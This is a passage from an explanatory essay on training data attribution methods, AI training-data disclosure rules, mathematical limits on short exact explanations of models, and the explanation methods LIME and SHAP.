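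These results are suggestive, but the formula assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which does not happen in large networks. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They reinterpret the formula as an estimate of how the finished model would shift if it had to fit one example slightly better while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. This more local interpretation is easier to defend, but it doesn't answer the question most people have.

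Another approach, a 2023 method called TRAK, shrinks the gradients. It multiplies each training example's gradient by a random matrix and stores the result, a much shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves how well two gradients line up, so the program can quickly compare a new output with every stored example. Averaging over several models makes TRAK more accurate, but Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that each extra model requires another gradient for every example.

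*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses text matching instead of gradients. It finds stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data, which runs to trillions of tokens, and ranks the documents that contain them. Because it uses a sorted index, doubling the data adds only about one step to each lookup. It fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code breaks the match into fragments so short that many unrelated files contain them. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom include a renamed variable, but far worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

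### Tests against retraining

In an early careful test of the gradient methods on language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They also objected, more basically, that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

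Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data, and record how the loss on a chosen test case changes. The score is the rank correlation between the changes a method predicted and the changes that occurred, so 1 means the method ranked them all correctly and 0 means it did no better than chance.

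Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, comes close to a perfect score. It replays the training run backwards and uses the chain rule to calculate how the final output depends on the weight of each example. This gives the exact influence function for that run without approximating the Hessian. The method needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in those weights have proportionate effects, and developers sometimes have to adjust their training procedure to achieve this. It also holds the random starting point and the order of the data fixed, so the result applies to one particular model, not to the average of the models the same procedure could have produced.

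When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The scores fell as they deleted more data, for the same reason that the straight-line estimate failed for the mean. Explaining one output with MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

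Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share this computation across many outputs. A single backward replay can measure any weighted combination of outputs, so they chose a few informative combinations and estimated the rest from those. They checked the results against 300 retrained models for each amount of deleted data. Their SPELL method covered 500 outputs with 100 replays, while MAGIC used 500 replays.

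| Model | Data deleted | Score with MAGIC | Score with SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Language model, 92 million parameters | 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 |
| Language model, 92 million parameters | 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 |

The counterfactual question can in principle be answered accurately, but cutting the computation to a fifth loses about half of the accuracy. The language model's near-perfect scores apply only to fine-tuning on 2,048 short passages, not to its pretraining.

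In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why the methods that need less computation fail. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that it could have learned the answers only from their documents. TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when one document stated each fact, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 stated each fact. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

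One problem was that the methods averaged over whole documents, although only a few tokens in each stated the fact. The usual loss made this worse because its gradient for a token contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. When $p$ is 99%, this factor reduces the token's contribution to a hundredth, so the facts a model has learned best produce the weakest signal. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

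They then deleted the highest-ranked documents from an existing collection of facts and retrained. The model's accuracy on those facts dropped by 30% with the original version of EK-FAC and by 46% with the corrected version, so the corrected version ranked more influential documents highest. For TRAK, the correction increased the drop from 8% to 40%.

Looking at tokens instead of documents has also helped in pretraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace a small language model's toxic output to its training documents. Deleting the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common words and odd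 tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity in models with up to a billion parameters fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

Few researchers can afford to retrain a language model from scratch to check an attribution. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports doing so for just four test passages, with at most 0.6% of the training data deleted. These experiments are all much smaller than the pretraining of a commercial model, so it is still unclear how accurate any of the methods would be at that scale.

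### Causing, resembling and containing

Suppose a model states that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Thousands of web pages contain that sentence, so deleting any one of them would probably not change the answer. An article about Wellington, the capital of New Zealand, resembles the answer but may not have affected it. A text can also cause an output without resembling it, as when training on lists of three-digit numbers made a model prefer wolves.

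Gradient-based attribution methods are meant to estimate which training examples caused an output, embedding methods find examples with similar meanings, and word-matching methods find examples with shared text. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models fine-tuned for five tasks. Methods of different kinds mostly disagreed, and the rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Word matching often picked out examples that merely shared a prompt template. Gradients and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because the model learned both as standard responses.

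In the tests by Yu and colleagues, word matching was better than the uncorrected gradient methods at finding the right documents. Every invented function had a unique name, which made its documents easy to find by searching. When a fact has a distinctive name and few sources, the documents that contain it are largely the same ones that cause the model to state it.

Matlin and colleagues distinguish data that contributed to an output from sources that support it. Which relation matters depends on why somebody is asking. A reader who wants to check a claim needs a supporting source, whether or not the model learned from it. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a test for this kind of support, in which language models are further trained on invented articles and an attribution method has to find the article behind each answer among deliberately misleading alternatives. Someone who wants to remove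 a harmful behaviour needs to know its causes. A copyright owner may care most about whether the model reproduced the text. These distinctions still matter for models designed for interpretability. Steerling-8B, for example, retrieves similar training data, but similarity alone does not establish a cause.

### Tracing an answer that needs reasoning

A model could have found the answer to a factual question in a handful of training documents, but the exact sum in an arithmetic question may never have appeared in its training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the two cases in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

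For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions, but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for mathematics usually demonstrated a method. For questions about the slope of a line, they included equations for calculating slopes and a JavaScript function that did so. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed.

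Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents had a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, so the study does not support the conclusion that influence on reasoning is spread over more documents. Ruis and colleagues think this difference may be noise. They searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rarer and more influential documents, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

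In either case, a complete answer would be too long to read. The top 500 documents for a single question contain about 256,000 tokens, more than most novels, but make up only 0.01% of the sample. Many more documents contribute a little each. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that influence was spread over many passages. A summary such as "the model learned this from worked examples and code" is readable and probably true, but it leaves out nearly all the documents that contributed.

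### What developers publish about their data

Gradient methods need the training data, and MAGIC also needs the means to replay the training run. For most commercial models, only the developer has these, so everyone else depends on descriptions of the data.

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a document explaining why and how people collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned it, and which uses it suits. A datasheet for the bank's records could have made clear that they covered only approved loans. One for the pneumonia records could have included the fact that asthmatics went straight to intensive care, but only if its author had realised that this mattered.

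Since 2023, researchers have tracked how much developers of large models disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a scorecard with 100 indicators on subjects such as data, labour and computing. Companies now help prepare the reports, and the 2024 edition led some of them to disclose new information. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies.

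Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in 2025. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, developers must describe the types and amounts of data, identify public datasets and other sources, explain any use of synthetic data, and state how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal material. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that they must list the websites that supplied the most data. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the rules require less detail about licensed data.

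The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty, including by imposing fines. The office can order corrections and follow up on complaints, but it will not audit the training content itself, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

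Compliance was poor when enforcement began. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so website owners could not check whether their pages were included. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google used one document for a whole family of models. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the group found a summary.

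The grades are preliminary and depend on the group's reading of the law, which the AI Office may interpret less strictly. The group set out its criteria with the Mozilla Foundation in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). The missing lists of websites are harder to excuse, since they are explicitly requested in the template. Even a perfect summary would not let anyone trace an output, because it would describe the sources without including the text.

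Developers of fully open models do disclose their training data. *Dolma* (2024) describes a public collection of three trillion tokens and a small language model, OLMo-1B, trained on it. OLMo-1B did better on average than TinyLlama, the most comparable model, but worse on most tests than StableLM 2, whose developers did not share the composition of their data. The models also differed in their training, so these results are weak evidence about whether openness itself reduces performance. OLMoTrace works because the OLMo developers published their data, and outsiders can use the same data to test competing attribution methods.

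### The case for withholding data

Developers keep training data secret partly because of competition. If training text determines much of a model's knowledge and behaviour, the choice of text is among a developer's most valuable assets. The EU tried to protect trade secrets by asking for a narrative description instead of technical detail. That seems a reasonable compromise for filtering methods and the exact proportions of the data mixture. But protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to omit which version of Common Crawl was used, because that information would help website owners much more than competitors.

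Developers also have a legal incentive to say little, because a list of sources could help copyright owners sue them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped websites in Anthropic's summary. It also found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources involved in current lawsuits. But one purpose of the EU rule is to help people exercise their rights, so the risk of being sued is a poor argument against complying with it. Developers have a better case for withholding the texts themselves, since publishing a copyrighted book in a dataset might be a further infringement, but they could still name the book.

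Privacy is a stronger reason not to release everything. Web text includes personal details people never expected to appear in a searchable collection. Withholding the data protects these people only partly, because, as Chen and colleagues note, neural networks can memorise private records. Matlin and colleagues also warn of a security risk, since knowing which training data produce which abilities could help an attacker poison a model or concentrate its harmful skills.

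These are reasons for controlling access, but they do not rule out inspection. A developer could let independent auditors search the data and run attribution methods on its own computers, then publish the findings without the underlying text. The auditors would have to commit to a method in advance. Schoenegger and Roth warn that, because the methods disagree so much, someone acting in bad faith could try several and report the one that gives the answer they want.

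## Mathematical limits on short and exact explanations

An auditor who has a model's code, parameters and training data still has to describe what the model does. The parameters themselves won't do, because a description is useful only if people can read it. How much shorter an exact description could be is a mathematical question, and the developer's disclosures do not change the answer.

### The shortest program for an object

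A one-line program can print a string of two million binary digits that consists of 01 repeated a million times. A string of the same length that records tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no pattern that a program could exploit, so any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this difference precise. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object:

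$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $x$ is the object, $p$ is a program of $|p|$ bits, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. Switching to a different programming language changes the result by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, a fixed number of bits that hardly matters for long strings. A model's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input.

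Nearly all strings are like the coin tosses and can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes through the count, which implies that fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

### A random rule with 20 inputs

Suppose a bank uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant to decide on loans. There are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of facts, and a decision rule is a table with a yes or no for each. If somebody fills in the table by tossing a coin for each entry, an exact description of the rule almost certainly needs about 1,048,576 bits.

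A description of 1,000 bits, or about 140 characters of plain text, would do little better than guessing, which would match the rule for 50% of applicants. Any single description, fixed before the coin tosses, should agree with about half of the $N$ rows. The probability that it agrees with a share of $\frac{1}{2}+t$ or more is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$, which for $t = 0.02$ is about $e^{-839}$. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, or about $e^{694}$, so the probability that any of them matches the rule for 52% or more of applicants is at most about $e^{-145}$.

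Longer descriptions can be more accurate, but the required length grows quickly as the error falls. For a typical random rule, a description that is wrong on a share $q$ of the rows needs about $(1-h(q))N$ bits, where $h(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$.

| Share of applicants matched | Bits needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 51.8% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 30,000 |
| 75% | 198,000 |
| 90% | 557,000 |
| 100% | 1,048,576 |

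Now suppose the bank approves a loan whenever an odd number of the 20 facts are true. The table for this rule, called parity, also has 1,048,576 rows, half of them approvals, and no single fact helps to predict the decision. But the expression `sum(x)%2` describes the rule exactly in eight characters, or 64 bits. A decision tree would need a separate path for each of the 1,048,576 combinations, because the last fact can always reverse the decision. A rule can therefore be very long in one format and very short in another, so a model's size does not prove that it has no short description.

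### A simpler function differs somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, used Kolmogorov complexity to study explanations. Rao treats a model as a function $f$ and an explanation as another function $g$, which people can use to predict what $f$ will do. An explanation counts as interpretable if $K(g)$ is no more than some limit $k$ on what people can take in. The error function is the smallest error that any explanation within this limit can achieve:

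$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g)\le k} \mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

The error $\mathcal{E}$ can be the largest disagreement on any input or the average disagreement over the inputs that occur in practice, and the choice matters a great deal.

Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, if $g$ is simpler than $f$ by more than a small constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, the program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be the more complex of the two. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, but it guarantees only one disagreement.

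For random yes-or-no functions, Rao goes further and states that every description is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs unless it is almost as long as the whole table. This is too strong. A description could list the decisions for 90% of the rows and guess "yes" for the rest, and it would be wrong for only about 5% of applicants. Rao's counting argument does support the claim for descriptions up to about 18% of the table's length. In the 20-input example, that is still about 189,000 bits, far more than most people would accept as an explanation.

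Training rewards a model for finding regularities, so a trained model is not a random function. An explanation can be much simpler than the model and still be right nearly always. Suppose the bank follows parity but reverses its decision for 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of facts. An exact description has to identify these exceptions, which takes about 11,500 bits, but the 64-bit description "parity" is still right for 99.9% of the combinations.

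### Inputs that never occur

Rao also claims that the average error is above zero for any explanation simpler than the model. That holds only if every input has some chance of occurring. Suppose ten of the 20 facts concern business accounts, which the bank does not offer, so they are false for every applicant. Applicants can then match only 1,024 rows of the random table. A list of those 1,024 decisions is right for every applicant, so its average error is zero, although the full rule is about a thousand times as complex.

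Rao's proof fails in such cases. Rao adds corrections for the missing inputs to the shorter description, which is supposed to contradict the premise by describing the full rule in fewer bits than the shortest possible description. But the missing rows are also coin tosses, so correcting them takes another 1,047,552 bits, which removes the saving and the contradiction.

This gap in the proof helps anyone who has to explain a model, because real inputs are usually a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static. Rao makes a similar point about smooth functions, whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate. One can approximate such a function by dividing its inputs into a grid and recording one value per cell. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 values and 20 inputs need $10^{20}$. If the real data lie close to a surface with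 fewer dimensions, the exponent falls to that surface's number of dimensions.

Rao treats the description's growth with the number of inputs as unavoidable, but the grid shows only that a description of this length is enough. A loan formula with 20 weights is also smooth, yet it fits on one line.

An explanation that works only for the usual inputs can fail when the inputs change. If the bank starts to offer business accounts, its list of 1,024 decisions will be no better than guessing for the new applicants. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a simplified model and the true one have average losses within $\epsilon$ of each other, but the simplified model's loss is higher by $\delta$ in some region of inputs. If the mix of cases changes so that an additional share $\lambda$ comes from that region, the simplified model's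 average loss will exceed the true model's by at least $\lambda\delta-\epsilon$. With $\delta$ = 0.5, $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.04. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will work for a new kind of customer.

### Explaining one decision at a time

A local explanation only has to match the model near one particular input. Even the random rule has short local explanations. For any applicant, the bank can report the decision and the 20 decisions that would have resulted from changing one fact at a time. This explanation is exact and takes 21 bits. Covering every change to two facts as well would take 211 bits. The applicant learns which small changes would have led to approval, although the rule as a whole has no pattern.

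Rao proves that, under the same limit on complexity, the local error is never larger than the worst error of a global explanation. For smooth models, a single number may be enough for an accurate local explanation. In the three-parameter loan model, changing an applicant's debt ratio by 0.05 changes the predicted risk by at most five percentage points. "About 50%" is therefore an accurate local explanation for the applicant with that risk, but it gives no reason for the prediction. Rao extends the result to larger neighbourhoods by dividing them into cells and having a program look up the value for each cell. The proof does not count the bits needed to store those values, so the result is established only for neighbourhoods small enough to need only one value.

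### The regulatory trilemma

Rao concludes from these theorems that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible explanation error. A regulator would have to limit the complexity of models, accept some error in their explanations, or accept explanations that people cannot interpret.

Rao argues that if capabilities are unrestricted, a model's complexity can exceed any limit on what people can take in, so every readable explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity grows. This does not follow, because the bound Rao uses is the smallest possible change to a single output, which stays the same however complex the model becomes.

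If a parity rule with 40 inputs has random exceptions for 0.1% of the input combinations, an exact description needs about 12.5 billion bits. "Parity" would still be right 99.9% of the time. A regulator who cared about average error could have a complex model and a readable explanation of it with an error of 0.1%.

The trilemma does hold for a stricter demand, since no law can require every model, however complex, to have a readable explanation that is right on every input. Few rules require that. Rao suspects that the EU AI Act's "sufficient transparency" may be contradictory, but the phrase need not mean exactness. Rao advises regulators to state how complex an explanation may be and how much error is acceptable, and to tolerate less error where the risks are higher. This advice is sensible even without the trilemma.

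### When the task itself is complex

Rao takes the model as given, but a developer can choose a different one. Much of a random forest's complexity may be an accident of how training resampled the data, and a simpler model might predict just as well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, therefore asked whether any model that performs well could have a short and exact explanation. They found that four conditions, which they call a quadrilemma, cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

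Earlier impossibility results covered particular kinds of explanation, such as feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. Suzuki and Wang allow an explanation to take any form, as long as a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They replace "interpretable" with "short", since nobody can interpret a text too long to read. They then prove this inequality:

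$$-\log Q(y\mid x) + L|e| + 2\log(L|e|+1) \;\ge\; C(y\mid x) + c$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | An input and an output, such as a question and its correct answer |
| $Q(y\mid x)$ | The probability that the AI gives to output $y$ after input $x$ |
| $-\log Q(y\mid x)$ | The AI's loss on that output, in bits if the logarithm has base 2 |
| $e$ | A completely faithful explanation of how the AI responds to $x$ |
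| $\lvert e\rvert$ | The number of characters in the explanation |
| $L$ | The most bits that any character takes up, which is 7 for plain English text |
| $2\log(L\lvert e\rvert+1)$ | A small allowance for marking where the explanation ends |
| $C(y\mid x)$ | The length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$ |
| $c$ | A constant that depends on the programming language and the rules for reading explanations, but not on the AI, $x$ or $y$ |

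The proof turns the explanation into a program. A computer that has the explanation can calculate the probability of every output and assign shorter codes to more probable outputs. An output with a probability of one in eight gets a code of about three bits, plus a small overhead. The explanation followed by the code for $y$ is enough to print $y$, so together they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that prints $y$.

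The random loan rule shows the tradeoff between loss and explanation length. Suppose an AI must fill in the whole table at once, so that $y$ is the table, there is no $x$, and $C$ is about 1,048,576 bits. An AI that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 1,048,576 bits. The inequality then allows a very short explanation, and "toss a coin" is exact. An AI that gives every correct answer a probability of 99% has a loss of about 15,200 bits. Ignoring the constant, an exact explanation of this AI needs at least 1,033,000 bits, almost as many as the table itself.

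Averaging over the cases that occur gives the same inequality for expected loss, expected length and expected complexity. The inequality also applies to models built to be readable. Such a model is its own exact explanation, so if the task is complex enough, it cannot both perform well and be short.

### Long explanations with a pattern

Suzuki and Wang's result also covers long explanations that might be easy to understand because they are regular, such as 01 repeated a million times. They point out that a regular text always has a short equivalent, the program that prints it. They first prove that the AI's loss plus the length of the shortest program for its behaviour must be at least about as large as the complexity of the output, and then replace that program with the written explanation. A long but regular explanation would imply a short program, which the first step already rules out.

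This deals with repetition, but people also use long texts that have no short equivalent. An accountant can find the provisions that apply to a client without memorising a country's tax law. Similarly, a person can follow one applicant's path through an enormous decision tree without memorising the whole tree.

It is also unclear how long an explanation can be before it is too long. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading non-stop at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits in a year. Reading a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take seven years. At that rate, a person could read 1,048,576 bits of text in under two and a half hours. Remembering that much would be harder, since the record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, which amounts to at most 233,000 bits.

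### Noise forces no explanation

Random noise in the output adds to the complexity on the right-hand side of the inequality without making explanations longer. If the output is a record of 1,000 coin tosses, its complexity is about 1,000 bits. The best possible AI gives each toss a probability of 50%, so its loss is also 1,000 bits, and "a fair coin" explains the AI completely. The noise adds about 1,000 bits to both sides of the inequality, and these cancel out.

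No AI's expected loss can be lower than the entropy of the outputs, which measures how unpredictable they are once the input is known. If the expected complexity of the outputs were no greater than their entropy, the inequality would hold for any explanation, however short. Suzuki and Wang prove in Proposition 7 that the complexity can exceed the entropy by any amount. Their example is an environment in which the correct output is always the same long, patternless string. There is no noise, so the entropy is zero and a perfect AI has no loss, but an exact explanation of that AI must contain the string.

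The example is artificial, but factual knowledge resembles it. A country's capital does not vary randomly from day to day, but no rule predicts it from the country's name, so an exact explanation of a well-informed model would have to list the capitals. The proposition does not show how much of the complexity of language is of this kind. By Suzuki and Wang's argument, complexity also cannot exceed entropy by much more than the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities, so a task that follows a compact law does not require a long explanation.

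Finzi and colleagues offer a way to separate structure from noise in a dataset, although they were studying the value of training data, not explanations. Among programs that run within a fixed time, they look for the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. They call that program's length the dataset's epiplexity, a measure of structure, and count the remaining bits as noise. In typical datasets, the structure is orders of magnitude smaller than the noise. This suggests that most of the complexity of ordinary data needs no explanation, although a small fraction of a dataset of trillions of tokens could still be far too long to read.

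An almost perfect AI may also have a much shorter explanation than a perfect one. Suzuki and Wang prove this by starting with a simple set of probabilities and moving a tiny amount of probability, $\delta$, to an extremely complex output. An exact description of the new probabilities has to identify that output, so it can be arbitrarily long. An AI that ignores the change keeps its short explanation, and its extra loss is at most proportional to $\delta^2$. They therefore had to base their inequality on the complexity of individual outputs rather than the complexity of the environment's probabilities.

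### From the theorems to real models

Nobody can insert the numbers for a real model into either theorem. The length of any program that reproduces a string is an upper bound on the string's complexity, but no general method can establish that a shorter program does not exist. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system has a limit above which nobody can prove the complexity of any particular string, even though nearly all strings exceed it. Suppose there were a proof that some particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits. A short program could search through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that reaches such a conclusion, and print the string in question. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof. Finzi and colleagues note that the limit is often only a few thousand bits.

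It is impossible to prove that a given language model has no short exact description. Suzuki and Wang instead argue from history that a short program is unlikely to write good text, since computers could not do so until developers built very large models. They rightly call this a hypothesis. This history is reasonable evidence about programs that people know how to write, but weaker evidence about all possible programs.

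A short description could also be useless to a reader. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its finished network is large, but as Finzi and colleagues point out, the rules and the training method are simple to describe. A program containing both, together with the starting point for its random numbers, could in principle recreate the network exactly. That program would be a short and completely faithful explanation in the sense of both theorems, yet a chess player could not learn from reading it why AlphaZero gave up a bishop. Kolmogorov complexity does not include the time a program takes to run, and a person cannot repeat the training in their head to understand a move.

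The quadrilemma also barely constrains systems that give short answers. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, since a program can contain the output and print it. For a bank's yes or no, that is about one bit plus a constant, so the inequality allows any single decision to have a short exact explanation. The pneumonia task also called for short answers, and a readable model did at least as well on it as a random forest. Even for a chatbot's 500-word reply, the inequality can require at most about 20,000 bits of explanation, or roughly another 500 words. An exact account of every reply the chatbot might give would surely be far longer, but the bound for one reply does not prove this. Treating many answers as one long output, as with the loan table, gives larger minimum lengths, but these depend on how much of that output is structure, which nobody knows.

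Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful. That is probably right for complex tasks, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. If a bank tells an applicant how much lower the predicted risk would have been without two late payments, the statement is short and exactly true. Neither theorem rules it out, because it describes only part of the model's behaviour. Suzuki and Wang recommend this kind of explanation, limited to the parts that matter for the application. They also accept surrogate models if people can tolerate the surrogate's lower performance.

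Their inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations, and they leave measuring partial faithfulness and finding its limits to future work. Rao's error function allows for partial faithfulness, but nobody can calculate it for a large model, and the general lower bound guarantees only that at least one output is wrong. Neither theorem rules out or guarantees a one-page summary that correctly predicts 99% of a chatbot's refusals.

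## Explaining a finished model through a simpler substitute

No theorem settles how faithful a short description of a particular model can be, so someone has to write a description and compare it with the model. If the bank keeps its forest of 500 trees and explains it with a surrogate, any loss is in the explanation. That loss is harder to notice because rejected applicants see the explanation but not the forest.

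### A straight line around one applicant

A method called LIME explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The program first describes the input in terms that people can read, such as the words in an email or the patches of an image. It makes many altered copies by removing some of the words or patches at random, runs the model on every copy, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words or patches to the model's outputs. The explanation $g$ is the one that minimises

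$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of $x$ the copy still contains. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ becomes less like $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, which can rule out explanations with more than, say, ten words.

Suppose an applicant has paid late and has high debt, and the forest predicts a 50% risk of default. If either fact or both were absent, it would predict 10%. Each fact can be present or absent, so there are four versions of the applicant. If LIME gives the real applicant a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each fact removed, the best fit starts at −8% and adds 27 points for each fact present.

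| Facts present | Forest's prediction | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and high debt | 50% | 46% |
| Only one of them | 10% | 19% |
| Neither | 10% | −8% |

Removing the late payments would lower the risk by 27 points according to the fitted line, but it would lower the forest's prediction by 40. If each removed fact cut the weight tenfold instead of by half, LIME would estimate the effect at 36 points. The user has to choose how quickly the weights shrink, and no choice is obviously correct.

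In LIME, faithfulness is local and means that the line's outputs are close to the model's on the altered copies, with the nearest copies counting most. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this and showing the result to the user. They also admit that a straight line may fit badly even close to the input, and that some reasons can't be expressed in the chosen terms. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible for the label.

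With 50 words instead of two facts, there would be about a million billion possible copies, so LIME has to use a random sample. Different samples can produce different explanations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this among other sources of uncertainty.

LIME can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages not used in training. For one message, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. As with the pneumonia records, the test data had the same quirk as the training data, so the accuracy score could not reveal it. Even an imprecise explanation was useful here, because any substantial weight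 on "Posting" would have been a warning.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. It borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

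$F$ is the full set of $M$ inputs, and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The formula amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the expected output, and averaging each input's change over every possible order.

Suppose the bank's other applicants have neither late payments nor high debt, so the average prediction is 10%. If the late payments come first, they add nothing and the debt adds 40 points. In the other order, the debt adds nothing and the late payments add 40. Each fact's score is its average over the two orders, which is 20 points. The two scores plus the 10% average equal the prediction of 50%.

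Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the prediction, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They also show that LIME produces these scores with a particular choice of weights. For the loan applicant, those weights make the line pass exactly through both the 10% average and the 50% prediction.

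SHAP scores are therefore faithful in the sense that, when computed exactly, they always add up to the model's output for that input. But the score of 20 is an average of two effects, the 40-point effect of removing the late payments and the zero effect of adding them to a typical applicant. Three honest bank employees could tell an applicant that the late payments mattered by 20, 27 or 40 points, all based on the same forest.

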